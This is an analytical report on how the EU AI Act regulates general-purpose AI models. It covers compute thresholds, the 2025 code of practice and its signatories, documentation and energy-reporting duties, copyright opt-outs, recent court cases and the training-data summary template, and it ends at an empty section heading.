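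The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions in licences. Under one paragraph, the licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and onward sharing on comparable terms. A later paragraph allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph is more specific and probably prevails, but a cautious developer might wonder whether it would lose the exemption if its licence banned weapons development.

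As a systemic-risk model, Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify for the exemption under any licence, unless Meta persuaded the Commission that it no longer belonged in that category.

### Models released before August 2025

Even after the extension for these models under Article 111(3) ends in August 2027, the Commission will not require providers to retrain them or make them unlearn anything if the providers cannot undo what they did in the past, or if information about the training data no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

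Newer models got no such extension. Providers that were training or planning a model with systemic risk in August 2025, for later release, had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first such model, but not an exemption.

The extension may matter less than it seems because providers replace their leading models quickly, and some will withdraw the older ones before they have to comply.

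### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Outside experts, whom its Joint Research Centre brought together between September 2024 and June 2025, helped it consider this issue. The European Commission (2025) published six reports from this work, including one on compute thresholds.

Distillation is probably the clearest problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student acquires some of the parent's abilities with much less compute. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, if those outputs are private, but not the compute used to train the parent.

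Suppose a developer trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent with 405 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this adds roughly 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although training the parent may have taken 3.8 × 10^25. The omission of the parent's training compute matters less if the student is weaker than its parent, as is often the case, and the parent is itself subject to the rules. But the parent is not subject to them if the developer never releases it and uses it only to train smaller models.

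With reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is measuring the compute. The developer lets the model attempt many tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. The guidelines do not discuss these attempts directly, but their general rule suggests that the compute used for them counts, since it improves the model. They exclude training separate reward models, which score the attempts. The 6 × P × D formula can miss much of the compute, because the model may generate far more text than it learns from, so the hardware method is safer. But even a perfect count does not measure how much the training improved the model. A modest amount of reinforcement learning on programming tasks could make a model much better at finding security flaws while barely changing its total compute.

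The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more time. Epoch AI therefore could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. It thought both were probably above 10^25 FLOP, and that the smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it. So a provider can offer reasoning models on both sides of the threshold.

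The Act addresses these problems by letting the Commission designate models as posing systemic risk under criteria in Annex XIII that include test results, autonomy and access to tools. This works well if the Commission knows about the model and has the staff to test it. But a provider below the threshold has no clear duty to tell the Commission about its model, and the Commission must issue a reasoned decision for each model it designates.

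Still, no other measure has compute's practical advantages. Providers know it before training and can calculate it easily, and it gives the Commission early warning of most of the models that should concern it. Benchmark results come later, and developers can train for them. Compute works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine first, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

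Another weakness is that outsiders can rarely check how much compute was used to train a model. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Llama model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 2 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model above the threshold.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because what counts as "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. This overstates the problem for classification, since the law sets the threshold and the Commission can designate models. However, each provider compares its own figure with the threshold.

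### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others that it could not confidently rule out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33. France's Mistral, the only EU developer on the list, has two. Epoch AI considers only nine of the estimates precise.

The list is not a count of models under the Act, because some of the listed models may never have reached the EU market. It may also count separately some models that the Commission would treat as one if they came from the same initial training run. The total has surely grown since mid-2025.

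Article 52(6) (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Customers who want to know whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk therefore have to rely on its provider or on estimates like Epoch AI's.

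*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of them would by then be far behind the most advanced models, but each provider would still have to comply with the systemic-risk obligations or contest the classification. The AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people, would have to handle both the compliance and the challenges.

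The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act as technology changes, but it does not appear to have used this power yet. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Spain's 2023 draft, would reduce the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk to a more manageable level for a while. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it had found above 10^25 in mid-2025, but more than 200 by the start of 2030. A higher threshold would also exclude more small, efficient models from the presumption, and the Commission would have to identify the dangerous ones itself.

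## 2025: the code of practice and the documentation every provider must keep

The AI Act states each duty of a model provider in a few lines. For example, Article 53 requires technical documentation but does not specify how precise it should be or how a company should measure its model's energy use. The Act left such details to a code of practice, and Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting one written by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply.

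### How independent experts wrote the code

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and these experts wrote the code. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) gives their number as 13. Work started with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at nearly 1,000, including model providers, downstream companies, civil society groups and academics. Representatives of member states and observers from outside the EU also took part.

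The European Commission announced that model providers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs at every stage of the drafting. The companies that would be governed by the code therefore had more access than most participants. But they knew best how they trained and documented their models, and the chairs could hardly have written workable rules without their input.

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, the measurable targets that a code should contain "as appropriate" under Article 56, and tightened the commitments on reporting instead. It also added a standard form for documenting a model. The draft contained two commitments for every provider and 16 more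 for providers of models with systemic risk. The final version kept the first two and reduced the 16 to ten.

The code's lack of indicators probably made it easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to tell how well signatories follow it. For instance, they commit to keeping their documentation up to date, but the code has no metric for how well they do so.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. If the experts had not finished by 2 August, the Commission could have adopted binding common rules instead. The code has three chapters, each with its own authors. The Transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers the documentation described below. Another chapter covers copyright, and the third covers safety and security for models with systemic risk only.

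### What a signature is worth

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that followed one would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission would have to assume it met its duties, as far as the standard covered them, unless evidence showed otherwise.

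The code creates no such presumption. Oliver and Bommasani write in their chapter that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". So the Commission could, in principle, find that a company had done everything in the code and still broken the Act. This seems unlikely to happen often because, according to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code on 1 August 2025.

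Signing the code makes supervision easier for a provider. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by "alternative adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain how these measures meet the duties, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

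The suggested gap analysis gives the code some influence even over companies that reject it. These companies do not have to follow the code, but the easiest way to satisfy the Commission may be to explain, measure by measure, why their own approach is as good as the code's.

A company can sign the code or withdraw from it at any time. If it opts out of a chapter, it cannot rely on the code for the duties in that chapter. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories would have to sign any new version, so companies that signed in 2025 have not agreed in advance to stricter terms.

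### The July 2026 change to Article 56(6)

In July 2026 the EU's legislators rewrote the paragraph on how the Commission assesses a code of practice. The table compares the two versions, using Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| | 2024 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code covers the duties | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
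| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Power to approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU | The Commission, by implementing act | No longer mentioned |

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so the change in the first two rows mainly affects the Board. The Board used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office, but now it only gives an opinion, which the Commission must take seriously.

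Article 56 did not specify what "general validity" would mean for a company that had not signed the voluntary code, so a provider could have feared that the Commission would one day turn it into something close to a general rule. The Commission no longer has that power. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

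The amendment removed the procedure for approving a code, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require alternative means of compliance from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" one. Read literally, this requirement would cover every signatory. Recital 41 suggests a more sensible reading, that providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital refers to Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but the legislators presumably meant Article 55(2), which lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on codes.

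If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission can still adopt common rules under Article 56(9) for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These rules would legally bind all providers, including those that had not signed the code.

### Who signed and who refused

At the start of August 2025 the code had 26 signatories, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. The page does not explain the lower number. The list still includes most of the best-known Western developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

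The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help everyone apply the code consistently. This is another advantage of signing, since many of the code's terms leave room for interpretation and the taskforce is an obvious place to discuss them.

Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, Newswav reported. This complaint about the EU's whole approach is hard to assess as an objection to any particular measure. Meta remained bound by the Act despite its refusal, and was still absent from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It did accept a different EU code that summer, on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. That code concerns AI systems and does not affect Meta's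 documentation duties as a model provider.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the code's transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, and a year later the Commission's list still showed it as having signed only the one chapter. Its refusal to sign the Transparency chapter is a little odd, since the safety chapter is much more demanding and a company can meet most of the Transparency chapter by filling in a form.

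### What providers must document, and for whom

Article 53(1) requires two sets of documents. Under point (a), a provider must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested its model and the results of the model's evaluation. It must give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under point (b), it must give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XI sets the minimum content of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers.

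Much of the content is the same in both annexes, which cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the licence. They also cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider cleaned and filtered it.

Authorities are entitled to much more about how the company made the model. Annex XI includes:

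- the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for
- the amount of data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases
- the computation and time that training took
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

Annex XII focuses more on making the model work inside a product. Downstream providers learn how the model interacts with other hardware and software, which software versions it needs, and how much text or other input it can take at once. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluations and adversarial tests for the authorities, a duty the code covers in its safety chapter.

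### The Model Documentation Form

The code combines both annexes in one *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories do not have to use the form, but they must record all the information it covers by the time the model goes on the market. Each entry has boxes showing who may receive the information, and the level of detail for some entries depends on the recipient.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
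|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
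| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | In days | A range | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

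Providers should give downstream companies their part of the form without waiting for a request. The authorities get their part only if the AI Office asks for it. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and it may ask only for entries that are strictly necessary for its work at the time.

A national authority has to request a provider's documentation through the AI Office. If the authority examining the recruitment firm's ranking tool wants to know what data went into the Californian company's model, it asks the AI Office, which requests the relevant entries from the company.

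Most of the written answers on the Form have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process, and together these add up to about 3,000 words. That may be enough to give an official an overview, but an engineer trying to find out why a model behaves badly would need much more. The code allows the AI Office to request additional information.

The Form requires less than the Act in two places. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the number of parameters, but the Form gives them only a range. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be "100B—500B", which also covers models a quarter of its size. Article 53(1)(a) also expressly requires documentation of the results of the model's evaluation, but the Form has no entry for them. A provider of an ordinary model could therefore complete every box and still leave out something the Act requires. This is one reason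 it matters that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The recruitment firm needs to know whether the model might treat older applicants unfairly, but the entry on bias goes only to the authorities. The firm can ask for more information, and a signatory must then provide whatever the firm needs to understand the model and comply with the Act. The signatory has 14 days to do so, except in exceptional circumstances, and may still protect its trade secrets. Article 25(4), which legislators reworded in July 2026, also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs for its high-risk tool.

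Even the full entry on bias would not help the firm much. It describes, in a recommended 200 words, what the provider did about bias in the training data, not how the finished model treats applicants, so the firm will have to test its own tool anyway.

Providers must keep this documentation current. Signatories revise it when they release an updated version of a model, and they keep the older versions until ten years after the model went on the market. An authority investigating a problem in 2030 should therefore be able to see what a provider wrote in 2026.

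### Energy use

Providers report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures. As a rough example, the training run described earlier, which reaches the systemic-risk threshold, uses 10,000 H100 chips for 23 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would use at most about 3,900 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment.

If a provider does not know its energy use, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources it used. Under the code, a provider may enter "N/A" if it cannot make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but it should then say what is missing. This exception could matter a lot, since many developers rent their computing power.

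The figures will also be hard to compare. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set a common measurement method in a delegated act, but until it does, each provider describes its own. One company might include cooling while another counts only its chips. The Commission has been consulting companies on how to measure AI energy use and on a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*.

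The Form covers the energy needed to run a model after release only indirectly. Providers report how much computation a sample task takes, such as generating 100,000 tokens, but need not report the total energy that all their users' requests consume. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that total could easily exceed the energy used in training.

Downstream providers receive neither figure, so a business cannot use the Form to choose whichever of two models uses less energy, which limits the duty's influence on the market. *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity demand will double by 2030.

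### Trade secrets and public access

The Act protects trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. A provider may withhold trade secrets from downstream companies, some of which may be its competitors, because Article 53(1)(b) does not override the need to protect them. Point (a), which covers documentation for the authorities, has no such provision. The AI Office can therefore see confidential details, but Article 78 requires it to keep them confidential and protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

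The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, asked for a similar arrangement while the experts were preparing the code, with different levels of disclosure for different audiences. The request probably did not change much, since the Act's two annexes already made that distinction.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, objects in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* that signatories do not have to publish their documentation, and it proposes public reporting. The code only encourages signatories to "consider" publishing some or all of it. The main thing every provider must publish about its model is a summary of its training content, which Article 53(1)(d) requires separately.

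The criticism is fair. Some entries, such as the exact amount of training data, could help a competitor, but it is hard to see what a provider would lose by publishing its model's release date, intended uses or training energy. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking how complete the documentation is. They can score what companies choose to publish, but a company's public report may be much more or less thorough than the Form it fills in for the AI Office.

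### The authorised representative

Under Article 54, the authorised representative of a provider from outside the EU works under a written mandate. It must:

- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to establish compliance, if the Office makes a reasoned request
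- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take on the model, including when it is part of another company's system

Besides forwarding letters, the representative gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU who holds the documentation. This is useful when the provider's offices and staff are in California or Beijing.

The representative must also end its mandate if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaking its obligations under the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office an early warning, though the representative is unlikely to discover a breach that the provider wants to hide, because the provider chooses the representative and supplies most of its information. The representative is more likely to notice plain failures, such as documentation that does not exist.

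## 2025 and 2026: copyright duties and the public summary of training data

Two of every provider's duties concern its training material. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the training content. The Act relies on a 2019 directive, which predates ChatGPT, rather than creating new copyright rules for AI.

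### The 2019 exception and the right to opt out

Copyright lets authors and publishers control who may copy their work, and training a language model usually involves a lot of copying. The developer downloads texts, puts them in a dataset, cleans them and feeds them to the model. In the United States, developers defend this as fair use, a flexible rule that courts apply case by case. The EU has specific exceptions instead, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, and a developer's copying has to fall within one of them.

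The relevant copyright exceptions are in Directive (EU) 2019/790, usually called the 2019 Copyright Directive. They cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, if they have lawful access to the work and the copyright holder has not expressly reserved its rights.

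Under Article 4(3), a copyright holder must make this rights reservation "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works on the public internet. Unless a newspaper reserves its rights, AI companies may therefore copy its freely available articles for mining without payment. Reserving them allows the newspaper to refuse or sell a licence.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers generative AI. Critics say it does not, because legislators in 2019 had analysis in mind, not software that writes texts competing with the originals. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the court, disagrees. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) found that training does involve copying protected works but that the exception generally permits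 it.

### The copyright policy, and training outside Europe

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that covers, in particular, how they use "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify and comply with rights reservations. Copyright holders could already sue a company that ignored their reservation. The AI Act also lets the Commission act against a provider that has no proper policy, even if nobody has sued it.

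The dispute is about where this duty applies. Most large developers are American and can do all their copying in the United States. Recital 106 says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the duty wherever the copying for training took place. Its purpose, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by training in a country with laxer rules.

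The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital goes too far. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy determines whether the copy is legal. If the Californian company from the earlier examples copies a French article onto a server in California, American law applies, and a reservation under the EU directive has no direct legal effect. Article 53(1)(c) only requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which the company is not breaking. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024), the recital "exceeds the legal provision it supports", and the Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot change what an article says. Quintais (2025) develops the argument at greater length in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*.

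The best reply is that the AI Act sets conditions for selling a product in the EU and is not a copyright law. The EU often regulates how imported goods are made. It bans timber logged illegally abroad, for example, without claiming that European forestry law applies in Brazil. On this view, the Californian company has not infringed EU copyright in California, but it still needs a policy of respecting reservations if it wants European customers.

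This reading seems closer to what the legislators wanted, and the alternative would make the duty almost pointless for the companies that matter most. But they put the crucial sentence in a recital rather than the article, which gives a provider a respectable argument if the Commission fines it on this ground. Providers that did not sign the code's Copyright chapter, such as Meta and xAI, have the most reason to try that argument. Signatories promise to respect reservations when they crawl the web, and the chapter does not limit the promise to crawling from Europe.

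### The five measures in the Copyright chapter

The code of practice turns the copyright duty into five measures. The whole code has 40, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The copyright chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a signatory can satisfy the AI Office and still lose a copyright case in a national court.

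Under **Measure 1.1**, each signatory sets out its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and makes particular people responsible for it. The code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not require them to.

**Measure 1.2** covers lawful access. Signatories promise not to get around effective technical protection, such as a paywall, when they crawl the web. They also exclude from their crawling websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that the code envisages an EU web page listing these sites.

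Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rights holders' alliance, objected to this measure when it appeared in the third draft. Its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* argues that the measure lets AI companies scrape every pirate site that no court or authority has yet recognised as one. Court proceedings take a long time and there are many pirate sites, so a list of recognised sites will always be incomplete. A copyright holder can still argue in court that a provider had no lawful access to a pirated novel, whether or not the site was listed. But the code gives signatories little reason to look for pirate sites themselves.

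**Measure 1.3** covers rights reservations. Signatories must use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit. They must also follow other "appropriate" machine-readable protocols, such as image metadata, if these have either been adopted by a standards body or are technically workable and widely used by copyright holders. Signatories must tell copyright holders which crawlers they use and how those crawlers handle robots.txt.

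**Measure 1.4** covers the model's outputs. Signatories take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and they forbid infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, whose providers cannot control what users do, a warning in the documentation replaces the ban.

**Measure 1.5** requires signatories to provide a contact point for complaints. Copyright holders and the societies that represent them can send a specific, substantiated complaint electronically, and the signatory must deal with it diligently and within a reasonable time. The measure sets no fixed deadline and specifies no remedy for a justified complaint.

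While some critics thought the drafts were too soft on AI companies, the think tank Bruegel (2025) called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", though it accepted the rules on pirated content and copied outputs. Its objection is as much to the 2019 directive as to the code, because the code could not abolish the directive's opt-out.

### How a newspaper's reservation can fail

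Suppose a Spanish regional newspaper decides in 2026 that no AI company may train on its articles, which are free to read on its website.

A newspaper first has to write the reservation. Robots.txt addresses crawlers by name, so the newspaper can admit a search engine and refuse an AI company only if it knows the name of the company's crawler, and it will miss one that appeared last month. It could refuse all crawlers, but then it would also disappear from search results. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes Szpunar's opinion, in which he notes that blocking bots through robots.txt "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines", and that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. Since 2023, Google has offered a separate robots.txt label for refusing AI training, which helps newspapers that know about it.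 The code only encourages companies with search engines not to let a reservation harm a site's place in the results.

Next, a crawler has to obey the robots.txt file. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out that the file is only a request and does not block bots. Signatories have promised that their crawlers will obey it. The newspaper has no such promise from anyone else, and its server records may not show who sent an unnamed bot.

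The reservation also covers only the newspaper's own site. If a partner portal republishes an article, or a reader pastes it into a forum, a crawler that finds the copy will check that site's robots.txt, not the newspaper's. Copied text usually carries no record of the owner's reservation, though metadata inside a photograph can survive copying.

Copies made before a publisher reserved its rights are probably the biggest gap. Someone may have collected the newspaper's articles in 2022, before it reserved its rights, and put them in a dataset that AI companies can download. A developer that trains on this dataset in 2027 never visits the newspaper's website. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft because its commitments mostly covered crawled data. That draft did require signatories to obtain adequate information about data from other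 sources, but the final chapter dropped this measure. The duty in the Act is not limited to crawling, so the AI Office could still ask a provider how its policy deals with downloaded datasets.

The company has already trained the model by the time the newspaper discovers any of this. The newspaper can complain under Measure 1.5, and the company can leave the articles out of its next training run, but removing their influence from the existing model is much harder.

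### What counts as machine-readable

The newspaper might instead write "no text and data mining" in its terms of use. Whether that would be enough is uncertain, as a German case about a photograph shows. LAION, a German non-profit, built a dataset of almost six billion links to images with descriptions, which companies later used to train image generators. To check that the descriptions matched, LAION downloaded the images, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

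The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because of the exception for scientific research, which allows no opt-out. It added, without having to decide the point, that an opt-out written in ordinary language might well be machine-readable now that AI can read such language. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION, but it was stricter about what counts as machine-readable. It did not accept that the agency's terms met that standard in 2021, when LAION made its copy. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

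The first court's remark is reasonable, since a company that sells software for understanding contracts should be able to build a crawler that reads terms of use. But those terms are long and often ambiguous, and a crawler visits millions of sites. Both sides would benefit from a short list of signals that everyone recognises.

The Commission started work on such a list in December 2025 by consulting on protocols for reserving rights (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, 2025). It aimed to identify workable, generally agreed protocols besides robots.txt, so that signatories know what Measure 1.3 requires of them. Without a list, each provider decides which protocols are "appropriate", and a copyright holder who picks the wrong one finds out too late to keep the work out of training. In *The Battle for Data*, a think-tank paper that Meta paid for, Biga (2026)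 defends the opt-out as a workable compromise but still says it needs standard machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid.

### GEMA v OpenAI and Like Company v Google

Two other cases concern AI models and their answers. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics and was therefore a copy of them, and that the mining exception did not cover such copies because they went beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

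*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, argues instead that a model contains no copies, because training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression. This is probably accurate for most texts. It is less convincing for lyrics that the model can recite, and the Munich court had to consider only such lyrics.

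Like Company v Google is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

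Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini for a summary. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool. (One of that size would hold 1,875.)

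The Hungarian court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026. Szpunar gave his opinion, which does not bind the judges, on 3 November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since then.

Szpunar concentrated on retrieval, where a chatbot fetches web pages while answering and uses them in its reply. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article because publishers do not own them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, gives two situations in which the chatbot may infringe the publisher's right to control copying. The first is when it reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is when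 its answer reuses the article's wording or way of telling the story so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

Like Company would probably lose under this test, since the dolphin summary does not appear to meet it. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them.

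He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. His view that the mining exception covers training is therefore an aside, and he called some of his remarks on such points provisional. A publisher can hardly prove that its articles are in a training set that only the developer has seen. Article 53(1)(d) is meant to help with this, but it did not yet exist during the period Like Company complains about.

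### The template for the public summary

The European Commission published a compulsory template for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The template drew on a consultation with more than 430 responses and on later comments from 111 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The summary covers every stage of training, from the first run to later fine-tuning, and all content, whether or not copyright protects it. The template has three parts. One identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of each type of data in one of three very broad ranges. For text, the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Meta would tick the same box for Llama 3 70B's 15 trillion as for a model trained on 50 trillion. Another part, on data processing, covers how the provider respected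 rights reservations and removed illegal content. The longest part lists the sources:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones, and a description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Very little, since the copyright holders already know |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
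| Data scraped from the web | Crawlers used and their behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of content, and the top domains |
| Data from users | Minimal information about data from the provider's own products |
| Synthetic data | The names of models on the market that generated it, and a description of any others |
| Anything else | A description in words |

The row on scraped data matters most to publishers. The provider ranks the web domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company lists only the top 5%, or the top 1,000 domains. A large provider that scraped five million domains would have to name 500,000 of them, while a small company that scraped as many could apparently stop at 1,000.

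For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but providers do not have to answer.

The summary does not cover articles that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model is also trained on them. Google could therefore publish a complete summary that doesn't mention the kind of use mostly at issue in Like Company v Google.

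Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If they train the model further on new data, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Each version links to earlier ones, so readers can see what the provider added. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model must name the original model in its summary.

The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can demand corrections. A provider that breaks the duty risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office will not check whether the provider used a particular work, so it cannot confirm or dispel the Spanish newspaper's suspicion.

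### What researchers found in published summaries

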